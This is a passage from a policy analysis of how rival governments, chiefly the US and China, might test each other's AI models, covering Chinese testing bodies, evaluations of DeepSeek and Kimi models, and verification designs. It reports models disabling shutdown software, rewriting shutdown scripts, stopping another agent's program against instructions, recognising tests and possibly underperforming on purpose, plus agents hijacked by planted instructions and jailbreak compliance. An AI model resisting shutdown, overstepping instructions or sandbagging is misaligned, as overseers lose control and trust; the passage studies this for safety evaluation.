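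Other Chinese organisations do run tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the industry ministry, invites companies to register their models for testing and issues certificates. Its test platform covers violent content, gender bias and "public order and morality", according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. In 2025 CAICT assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) and rated two high risk. But it anonymises most of its results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), so a foreign institute that reads them learns that some Chinese models have serious flaws but often not which ones.

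The Shanghai AI Laboratory probably has the strongest technical team. It runs OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform, and has published safety tests that cover biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It also trains its own frontier models, which helps its staff understand what they are testing but makes it a competitor of the companies it would test. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that the lab has legal authority to demand a model before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a model.

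The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, is the organisation with legal powers. It also runs online censorship, and Elmgren and Guest considered it much less suited to working with foreigners. Chinese rules don't require developers to have experts attack their frontier models regularly, according to a Chinese law professor whose views ChinAI summarised. They depend mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting problems in time.

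Paul Triolo, one of the contributors to the report from Shanghai, thinks foreigners have been wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. He says China is building a network in which Shanghai supplies most of the testing technology and Beijing works out which risks matter and what the standards should be. That is a fair description of how the work is divided, but a foreign institute that wants to share a pre-release test needs a partner that can get access to the model, and no Chinese testing body is known to have that power. The institute would have to persuade the developer and several parts of the government separately, and any of them could refuse.

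### The risks of cooperation between rivals

Bucknall and colleagues identified four risks that a government might see in working with a rival on AI safety. The work could speed up AI development everywhere. It could help the rival more than the government's own side. It could expose secrets about other important technology, such as the defences of a power grid. And it could give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden weakness in shared software.

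They applied these risks to research on evaluation methods. The last column extends their reasoning to a foreign institute testing a Chinese model.

| Risk | In joint work on evaluations | If a foreign institute tests a Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up AI everywhere | Low, though developers may start training towards a difficult test | Low |
| Helping the rival more | Significant if the partners share elicitation techniques, which can also improve a model | Runs both ways: the developer sees the tester's techniques, and the tester sees what the model can do |
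| Exposing other secrets | Depends on the subject: high for cyberattacks, low for false or biased answers | High if the test uses real Chinese software or networks |
| Opportunity to do harm | Low for a shared set of questions, higher for a joint test with special access | High if the tester can reach the developer's systems or keeps a flaw to itself |

The second risk is that testing could help developers make their models more dangerous. Telling a model to "think step by step" began as a way to get better answers and later became part of how some developers set up their models. Similarly, an American institute that elicited a Chinese model's full hacking ability might show its developer how to sell a model that is better at hacking. A precise test for a dangerous ability can also help someone trying to build that ability measure their progress.

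Bucknall and colleagues judged that rivals would find it harder to cooperate on evaluations than on agreeing written procedures or developing ways to verify claims. Written procedures, such as a definition of an AI incident, mostly record what both sides already know. Verification methods could check, for example, how much computing power a company used to train a model. Bucknall and colleagues did not conclude that rivals should avoid joint evaluations.

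A developer might accept verification but refuse a test partly because a test may show the other side something the developer didn't know itself. Verification only checks whether the claims the developer chose to make are true.

One suggestion for reducing the risk is that rivals start with less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to give false or biased answers. This is technically sensible, but it doesn't work so well for China and the United States because the two governments disagree about which political answers are false, and CAISI has already used this subject to criticise DeepSeek. Chemistry questions might cause fewer arguments, even though they are more dangerous if they leak.

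The four risks also leave out what American officials might say about the results. Bucknall and colleagues focused mainly on technical risks and didn't claim their list was complete. For China, the political use of results is probably at least as important as any of the four, and better encryption or a more secure test site wouldn't prevent it.

### Would Washington let a Chinese-overseen body test American models?

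The US government would almost certainly refuse to let Chinese institutes test American companies' models, too. Suppose the Shanghai AI Laboratory asked for early access to OpenAI's next model with the safeguards switched off. The laboratory has government backing and builds competing models, so OpenAI would be helping both a competitor and a rival state. The US government restricted even British testers' access in 2026, so it would be very unlikely to allow Chinese testers in.

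Chinese testers would also struggle to test American models without permission. In their warning about distillation, the security agencies advised American companies to look for unusual patterns of use and to "subtly alter" the answers they give suspected copiers. A Chinese institute that sent thousands of difficult questions through an ordinary account would look much like a copier. It might unknowingly get deliberately worse answers and underrate the model as a result.

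The American fear of copying has some basis, but a test needn't involve much data. Running 1,000 tasks ten times each would produce 10,000 transcripts, about 0.3 percent of the number of exchanges Anthropic traced to Moonshot. The two governments could agree on a limit. The fear that testers would learn how to attack American computers is harder to address, and China has the same fear about American testers.

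If the United States proposed testing only Chinese models, it would therefore be asking China to accept something it would reject for itself. A Chinese refusal would be unsurprising, even if it wasn't good for anyone's safety. It would also be poor evidence that a particular Chinese model is dangerous, since a government with safe models would have most of the same reasons to refuse.

Chinese officials might be slightly more open to British testers than American ones, because Britain is less of a direct competitor. But UK AISI works closely with CAISI, so Chinese officials would probably assume that its findings would reach Washington.

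### The Chinese case for verified testing

Some influential people in China want independent testing, and a few have argued for it publicly. Dong's article is one of the clearest examples, because its complaint about American standards leads to a proposal for better checks. Dong thinks the usual advice, to build trust before cooperating, has the order wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their weapons without first trusting each other, using satellites, seismic sensors and inspections so that neither had to rely on the other's good intentions.

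Dong wants AI models rigorously tested before release to see whether they can write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge, or deceive and manipulate people. After release, the system would keep records that nobody could secretly alter, showing which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Cryptography would let outsiders check some of these facts without seeing the weights. Third parties would run the tests, and others could repeat them.

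Dong acknowledges that a single certificate wouldn't be worth much, because models change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test. The checks would have to continue, and governments would still argue about where to draw the red lines and where the test questions came from.

Other Chinese experts have spoken more strongly about the danger. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about advanced AI. Zeng Yi, who leads the Beijing institute that hosted UK AISI, warned the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction (MIRI, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026). CnAISDA's launch document called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could threaten human survival. Seventeen Chinese companies, including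 DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed a domestic set of safety commitments.

It is hard to tell how much influence these experts have. Singer and colleagues thought in 2025 that the experts were still a minority in a policy world focused on growth, and that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a seat in international discussions. On a visit to Shanghai in 2026, Alvin Wang Graylin heard that regulators still understood safety mostly as control of information, and found that developers thought little about losing control of their models. Triolo, who also visited that year, thought the discussion had changed a lot within a year and called President Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking. Both may be right, since Graylin was describing regulators and companies while Triolo was mostly describing researchers.

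Several of Graylin's Chinese contacts also expressed unprompted support for an international standard for safety evaluations, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear facilities. He heard interest in countries recognising each other's tests as well. So at least some of the people who would object to an inspection by CAISI don't object to inspection as such. Dong's condition is that the checks be independent and designed by both sides, but the article doesn't name the third parties who would carry them out. Beijing and Washington would probably struggle most to agree on who those should be.

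## What can be learned about a rival's model without its government's consent?

A safety institute can test a rival country's public models without an agreement between the two governments, by downloading the weights or opening an API account. American and British testers have already learned a good deal about Chinese models this way.

### Downloading the weights or using the API

An institute that downloads a model has full access to it and can keep its private questions secret from the developer, and the developer can't change the model halfway through the test. The main obstacle is size. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and UDN's *日、美合作AI實力調查 中國Kimi K3排名第6* puts the cost of hosting it privately at millions to tens of millions of yen. Even with the weights heavily compressed to half a byte each, an institute would need 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold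 the model.

Testing through an API needs no special hardware, but it exposes the questions and requires the tester to trust that the answers come from the right model. In November 2026 an intruder at Prime Intellect, a company that hosts open-weight models, replaced its copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with one altered to stop refusing requests. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* reports that the altered copy did as well as the original on two ability tests but refused only one of 100 harmful requests, compared with 98 for the original. An institute measuring the model's ability during those two days would have noticed nothing, and one measuring its safeguards might have blamed DeepSeek. Running the same requests on a downloaded copy would have exposed the swap.

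An advantage of the API is that it sometimes opens before the weights are released. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, so testers could start while Moonshot could still withdraw the model.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation tested DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 on 19 benchmarks. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 percent more.

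In security tests, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow planted malicious instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models, according to NIST.

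Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking that November, and CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time. It solved 40 percent of one set of hacking challenges, the same as DeepSeek V3.1, while GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent, but it slightly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest. The model agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when testers asked in Chinese and 7 percent when they asked in English, so an English-only test would have missed most of the political bias.

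In an evaluation published in May 2026, CAISI ran a downloaded copy of DeepSeek V4-Pro on cloud chips, using the settings DeepSeek recommended. To check its setup for mistakes, it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public set of science questions. It then ran nine benchmarks, two of which used non-public tasks.

V4-Pro scored 90 percent on the public science questions, just below Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 91. On a private test that involved rewriting software tools in another programming language, it scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. DeepSeek's published results put the model about two months behind the American frontier, whereas CAISI estimated eight months. DeepSeek may have chosen tests that suited its model, or the training data may have contained some of the answers. CAISI had committed to its list of tests beforehand, so it couldn't have waited to see the scores and then picked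 tests that made V4-Pro look weak.

To get a single estimate from so many tests, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI's software finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. On its scale, every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4-Pro has an even chance of solving. The method assumes that one kind of ability explains every score. That is a rough assumption for a model like Kimi K2 Thinking, which was excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking.

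### The joint test of Kimi K3

The British and American institutes published a joint cyber test of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after its release and four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. They used two main tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack, where the last stage is running any code the attacker chooses. The other test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

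| Result | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws turned into a full attack | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network attack | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete runs of the network attack | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and the other figures come from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 outperformed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks, which scored 24 percent on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on average.

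Kimi K3 was clearly behind the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. That matters more than its average of 17 steps suggests, because a patient attacker can keep trying. Ten attempts are too few to tell how often an attack would succeed, since one success is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one, with a deliberate path for the attacker, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone had given it a way in.

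The institutes' estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is much less certain than the individual scores because it rests on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' estimates drew on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. A model that is unusually good or bad at attacking browsers would get a misleading overall score from this one benchmark. The institutes attributed the narrow choice of tests to how Kimi K3 was hosted, but gave no details. They may have been reluctant to send their private tasks to someone else's server.

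The institutes also tested the closed American models without the filters that their public versions have, to measure the most the models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of ability, but it probably understates how useful Kimi K3 is to a criminal with an ordinary account, because a stronger American model might refuse to help.

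Moonshot later released the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open Weight AI Model Kimi K3 Completes Simulated Network Attack*. An institute with enough computers can now run the tests that were impossible in July because the model was hosted.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

UK AISI's broader comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimated that the leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

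The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten runs at the simulated network, The Last Ones. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On the network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The institute considered the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be a little smaller.

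The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about two months behind by DeepSeek's own figures, five on UK AISI's short tasks and eight on CAISI's mix of subjects. On the simulated network, it did worse than an American model that was seven months older and wasn't a leading model even when it was released. "Four to seven months" is a reasonable summary for GLM-5.2 but understates V4-Pro's gap.

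Price may matter to attackers as much as the capability gap between models. UK AISI estimated that a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6.

The estimate gives defenders a rough idea of how long they have before an ability reaches people whom no developer can monitor or ban. It is not a forecast, and UK AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jumps that closed ones made in April 2026. Closed models have since improved again. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes results that UK AISI released in December, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If the gap stayed at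 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra in early 2027.

### What an API alone can reveal

Fangcun AI, a safety company in Beijing, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026 with no more access than a foreign customer could buy. It used the public API and took no money, free computing or private access from DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The 34 evaluations checked whether an agent running on the model would exceed its instructions, evade human oversight or manipulate people.

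When Fangcun warned the model that a shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. When Fangcun also told it explicitly to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 percent. In another long task, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

An API suits this kind of experiment, in which testers change one instruction and count what happens. The drop from 39 to 2 percent suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its job and did not resist shutdown in all circumstances. Anyone running an agent on the model can use this result by adding the instruction.

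The percentages are harder to apply to normal use because the model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test. The 39 percent figure is too low if the model behaves better when it expects someone to be watching, but may be too high if it treats an obviously artificial scene as a puzzle to solve. DeepSeek also offers this version's weights for download, so testers could look for the internal activity that goes with recognising a test, suppress it and see whether the behaviour changes.

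Fangcun ran the test from 4 to 25 October, but DeepSeek (2026) did not release this version until 17 October. Without private access, Fangcun must have spent the first 13 days on something else, perhaps the September version of V4.1 Flash or the older models it used for comparison.

### What Chinese developers publish

Foreign institutes can also read the developers' own safety results, though until recently there was little to read. In September 2025, a source told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for severe risks, but the newspaper's article, *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says*, said Chinese companies did not publish such findings. After DeepSeek released V3.2 that December, Transformer complained in *The problem with DeepSeek* that outsiders could not tell whether the company had tested it for safety.

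Chinese developers began working with outside testers more often in 2026. Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* reports that Tencent had Fangcun and the Israeli-American start-up Alice review its Hy4 model, and that Z.ai worked with the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI.

DeepSeek then paid Concordia AI a fee agreed in advance to test the August version of V4-Pro, and had no right to change or block the findings. Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) ranked the model below the best open and closed models in cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. The model could help a person find and exploit flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

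Without the filters, as in a downloaded copy, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of relevant cases, compared with 12 percent with them. The 40 percent needs the same caution as Fangcun's 39 percent, because Concordia also saw frequent signs that the model recognized it was being tested in the shutdown tests. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's answers lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and the filters improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points.

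Concordia had DeepSeek's cooperation but still worked through an API, without access to the model's internals. A foreign institute could repeat much of this work on its own, and would probably want to, since DeepSeek was Concordia's client.

### What testing public models misses

CAISI's eight-month gap is between the best models each country has publicly released. It can't show what a Chinese developer is training now or has decided to keep private. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes a persistent fear in Washington that China has a secret advantage that benchmarks don't capture. Qian thinks much of this fear rests on poor evidence, but testing public models can't rule out a better private one.

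A company might also use an unreleased model for months to write software or do AI research, or lend it to a government agency. Without an account, outsiders can't test that model, and they may not know it exists. Even if they later test the public version, they won't learn what the company did with earlier ones.

A tester can't read from the weights which data the developer used, how much computing power training took, or whether staff saw worrying behaviour during training. This makes it harder to find the kind of hidden behaviour that concerned the Republican chairmen in their November report for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China. A model could write sound code except when a prompt contains a particular phrase. A tester with the training data might notice that phrase, but one with only the weights would have to guess it or find traces of it inside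 the model.

Most of these tests also come too late to prevent a release. CAISI published its results for V4-Pro on 1 May, a week after DeepSeek released the preview version. By then the weights were public, so a bad result could only have helped defenders prepare. Transformer compared this with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that was found after release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate. The Kimi K3 test left Moonshot four days to reconsider, but the institutes had no power to make it do so.

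### DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights

DeepSeek may stop publishing the weights of its most capable models. On 3 December 2026 it issued a 12-page policy that rates each new model in four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the rules for publishing a model's weights depend on how it compares with other models in each area.

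| Tier | Ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the leading closed ones | An analysis against its red lines, measures to reduce the risk, tests without filters, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

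The red lines are levels of danger that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that the company rates each area separately, so a model with a modest overall score could still be L3 for cyberattacks. According to Inc. Russia, if DeepSeek can't show a safety margin, it can delay the release, publish a different version or limit some abilities. DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer the model through its website and API.

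An L3 model could therefore be on sale worldwide while its weights stay in China. These models most need outside testing, but foreign institutes would have the least access to them. The institutes could use only the API, usually with its filters on, and couldn't check that DeepSeek had left the model unchanged between tests. If DeepSeek published a weaker version instead, a test of the download would understate what the API version could do.

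DeepSeek has good reasons for the policy, since withholding weights also keeps them from criminals. It promises to test models without filters before publishing weights, and to keep its testers independent of the teams that manage releases. Each model's public description will list the risks DeepSeek considered and its reasons for releasing the model. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and it has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. Foreign institutes may therefore get its conclusion without the evidence.

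The policy may not restrict much at first. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that DeepSeek has not closed any particular model, and Concordia's findings would have put the August version of V4-Pro at L1 in every area. But the L3 rules could apply sooner than UK AISI's gap suggests, because DeepSeek compares its models with closed ones available through an API. If it leaves out models that Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, such as Mythos 5.1, the threshold for L3 will be below the real frontier.

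Other Chinese developers may also keep publishing. Webster (2026) observed in *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that open releases have continued despite predictions of a government clampdown since January 2025, and that President Xi called for openness and sharing in July. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) cautioned in *Beyond DeepSeek* that state support for open-weight models may not last, and the draft export controls give Beijing another way to limit access. If Moonshot or Alibaba publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's threshold for L2 rises with it, and more of DeepSeek's models qualify for ordinary release. If those companies adopt DeepSeek's rules instead, a foreign institute that wants to test a leading Chinese model without its filters will have to ask the developer.

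## What testing arrangement might a rival government accept?

Rival governments could arrange tests of AI models in at least five ways. Each country could test its own models by a protocol that both had written, or both could test the same public model. They could send testers to each other's developers, have a neutral country or an international agency do the testing, or rely on technical proof that a developer ran an agreed test on an agreed model. The arrangements that keep models and staff at home are the easiest to accept, but most of them are easy to cheat on.

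A country that cheats on a test for dangerous abilities will usually make its own model look weaker than it is. A low score spares the developer any pressure to delay a release and hides what the government might do with the model.

### Each country tests its own models

The two institutes would first agree on the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts, the token limit and the scoring. Each would then test its own country's new models before release and send the other the scores. No foreigner would use the models during testing, and the weights would stay in their home country.

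Governments could take a while to agree on what to test. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that Chinese policymakers worry less about AI threatening human existence than about political and social risks, such as deepfakes of leaders or chatbots that people become dependent on. Chan sees more common ground on cyberattacks and runaway systems. Chinese guidance also covers some dangers that worry American testers. The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* reports that a framework from a Chinese standards committee lists models that deceive evaluators and models that break out of test environments.

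For *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked 13 people which subjects the US and Chinese governments could usefully discuss. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six worked on AI safety or in unofficial dialogues. Chemical, biological and nuclear threats ranked near the top when the two groups' ratings for value and feasibility were combined. But the former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two of the 12 subjects: nuclear risk, and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The sample is tiny and came from Kimmel's contacts and their referrals, but the officials' pessimism is worth taking seriously because they took part in the earlier talks.

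The easiest way for an institute to cheat would be to put less effort into testing. If it spends one day on elicitation instead of five, the model will get a lower score, and nobody abroad could prove that the low score was deliberate. The institute could also alter the results or leave its best model out of the test.

Spot checks would catch altered results fairly well. If an institute doctored 50 of its 1,000 transcripts and the other side chose 60 at random to read in full, the chance of picking at least one doctored transcript would be about 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95 percent, though the reader would still have to notice the change. Spot checks wouldn't expose a half-hearted test that the institute had recorded honestly, or a test of the wrong model.

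The other country could also repeat the test once the model was public. If the public version scored much higher than reported, the first testers were either careless or dishonest. A lower score would prove little about a closed model, because its filters might have blocked the answers. American testers could use this check more easily than Chinese ones, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China.

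### Both countries test the same public model

The institutes could instead pick one American and one Chinese open-weight model, each download both, and compare file hashes to make sure their copies were identical. Each would run a shared set of tasks and some of its own, and then they would exchange transcripts.

Nobody could swap the model, and either side could rerun any result it doubted, so an institute would gain little by reporting a false score that its partner could check the next day. It could still hold back its best elicitation techniques or a flaw it had found, and its partner would probably never know.

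The United States and China could test models together without agreeing on any regulation. In a China Daily article summarised in ITIF's *China US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025), Daniel Castro similarly argued that joint research and attacks on models to find their weaknesses don't require shared laws. The American institute began this way with its British and Singaporean counterparts in 2024, when all three tested Llama 3.1 405B.

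A test of public models is mainly useful for checking whether the two institutes measure the same thing. If they get similar scores on a shared model, a later disagreement about a closed model is less likely to come from a faulty set-up. The test reveals nothing about the closed models that worry each government most.

### Sending testers to each other's developers

A few testers would travel to the developer's office with their tasks on a sealed drive. They would run the tasks on the developer's computers while its staff watched, agree on the scores before leaving, and destroy the drive. The other country's testers would make a matching visit in the same month.

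The host could load a weaker model than the one it planned to sell, or secretly record the tasks. The visitors could use the trip to spy. If the model were already in service, the visitors could ask to test copies on servers they chose, which would make substituting a weaker model much riskier for the host. If the model were unreleased, the visitors would have no public version to compare it with until launch day, so they would record its hash and check it against the released model later.

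*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that countries were obeying a ban on certain AI research, and several would suit a testing visit. Inspectors could interview researchers with an official from the researchers' own country in the room. Auditors could work inside a company full-time, as regulators have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher also points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a country can't refuse a short-notice "challenge inspection". No country has ever demanded one. Demanding one amounts to an accusation, so routine visits on fixed dates would probably be more useful.

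If China let foreign testers into its laboratories, it would be giving them a role that its own independent testers don't yet have. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but the current rules give outside evaluators no continuing place inside a laboratory, according to The Indian Express' interview with the analyst Poe Zhao. American law doesn't either, though Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside the leading companies, with access to training as it happens.

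### A neutral country or agency does the testing

A neutral tester could collect tasks from both governments, run them on both countries' models under the same conditions, and send both governments the same report. Developers could give the tester access to their models through an API or on a controlled machine in their own country.

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described a body that would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. They compared it with the agencies that oversee civil aviation and nuclear energy. They thought adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be "highly difficult", although the major powers could have a shared interest in safe systems, and that an arrangement to reduce the risks from smaller-scale rivalries might be feasible. They doubted that such a body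 could keep its standards up to date while AI changed so fast.

It is hard to find a tester that both sides would consider neutral. China isn't in the Network, and no major Western democracy is in the cooperation organization that China launched in July (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Singapore's institute may be the best existing candidate. It belongs to the Network, has worked with a Beijing laboratory and took part in Google's enclave pilot. But Singapore is a small country that depends on both powers for trade, and either could pressure it.

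A developer could deceive a neutral tester as it could a visitor, by swapping in a different model. The tester could also be biased or incompetent. To check for this, each government could take an open-weight model that it had already tested thoroughly and submit it under a false name. If the tester's score was far from the known result, the government would have good reason to doubt the tester's other scores.

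### Proof that a test took place

A developer could prove that it had run a particular test without showing anyone the model. It would first send both governments a hash of the weights, which would commit it to that model without revealing the weights. It would receive the test questions only after that, so it couldn't train the model on them and still match the hash. After the run, it would send back an unforgeable statement containing the score and the hashes of the model and the test.

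A secure enclave can sign a statement that the model gave certain answers, provided both sides trust the chip. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead. The developer's computer produces a file that anyone can check to confirm the answers came from the model, without seeing the weights. Producing the file takes far more computing power than running the model, so the method is better suited to short questions than to an agent that works for hours. An agent also uses outside tools and websites, which the proof would not cover unless their records were trustworthy too.

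David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has argued that the United States could never check whether China kept its promises on AI. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Sacks was talking about broad commitments such as a slowdown, and it would be very hard to rule out a secret project. It is much easier to check that a particular model got a particular score on a test, but even a sound proof of the score may concern a model that the developer never intends to use.

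### Swapped models and hidden abilities

To catch a swap, testers have to check that the model people use is the one they tested. The most direct way is to compare the tested model's hash with hashes from randomly chosen servers after release. If the developer won't allow that, testers can send the public version the same prompts they used in the test and compare the answers. The prompts have to cover refusals as well as ability. When an intruder replaced a copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in November, the altered model matched the original on two ability tests but refused one harmful request in 100, while the original refused 98.

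An honest developer may also change its model between the test and the release, for example to fix a flaw that the test found. The released model's hash would then not match the tested model's. The protocol would have to state which changes require a new test. Otherwise, a developer could swap in a different model and call it an update.

Even if a hash confirms that testers have the right model, the results can mislead if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. A developer could train a model to underperform on certain kinds of task. Models can also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and Chinese testers saw signs of this in DeepSeek's models.

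To check whether a model underperforms on tests, testers can disguise some tasks as ordinary work. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 obvious test tasks and 45 of 100 disguised tasks of the same difficulty. The gap is 15 points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 13, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. Testers could then train a copy briefly on similar tasks. If its score jumps after a handful of examples, it probably had the ability already. This step requires access to the weights or a developer willing to do the training, so it would be difficult in a quick visit and almost impossible through an ordinary API. Even a clear result wouldn't show whether the developer made the model underperform on purpose or the behavior arose on its own.

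### The designs against the objections

China would likely have five kinds of objection to a foreign test, and the United States would share most of them. The table gives a judgement of how well each design addresses them.

| Design | Leaked secrets | Biased standards | Hostile use of results | Loss of sovereignty | Unequal access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each tests its own models | Mostly answered: only scores and some transcripts leave | Partly: both write the protocol | Not answered | Answered: no foreign tester | Partly: Americans can check more results later |
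| Both test a public model | Answered: the weights are already public | Partly: each can add its own tasks | Partly: the results concern models that anyone can test | Answered | Partly: China's best models are more often public |
| Matching visits | Not answered: foreigners are on site | Partly | Not answered | Not answered | Answered, if the visits really match |
| Neutral tester | Partly: fewer rivals see the model, but another body could leak | Partly: someone still chooses the tasks | Partly: the tester can limit what it reports | Partly: depends on its powers | Answered, if both submit equal models |
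| Technical proof | Mostly answered, if the method is secure | Not answered: it proves the score, not the value of the test | Not answered: a bad score becomes harder to deny | Mostly answered: the test can stay at home | Partly: depends on whose chips both must trust |

None of the designs fully prevents hostile use of results, since a government could cite even an honest high score to argue for tighter chip controls. The institutes could limit the damage by telling each other only whether a model scored above or below an agreed level, and by publishing both countries' results on the same day or not at all. A government could still leak a result, and the main deterrent would be that the other government could leak one in return. That might work reasonably well between two countries with similar models, since each would hold results that could embarrass the other.

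Visitors would learn more than the model's answers to their tests. The speed of its replies would give them a hint about its size, and the equipment in the building might show where a Chinese company got its chips. The developer could keep the computers elsewhere, let the visitors use a plain terminal, and deliver every answer after the same delay. That would protect most of its secrets but also make it easier to substitute a different model, because the visitors would no longer see which machine they were testing.

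A neutral tester wouldn't settle the dispute over standards, because someone still has to write the tasks. Each government could write half of them, and the tester could report the results for each half separately. If American models did well on the American half and badly on the Chinese half, readers would at least see the disagreement, which an average would hide.

Equal access is difficult even with public models. American testers would examine a model close to China's best, while Chinese testers would examine one well behind America's closed models. The countries could choose two models of similar ability, which would be fair but less informative. Or Washington could offer supervised access to a closed model in return for access to an unreleased Chinese one. Trump ruled out something like this in September, telling reporters that the United States was leading and that he was "not looking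 to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

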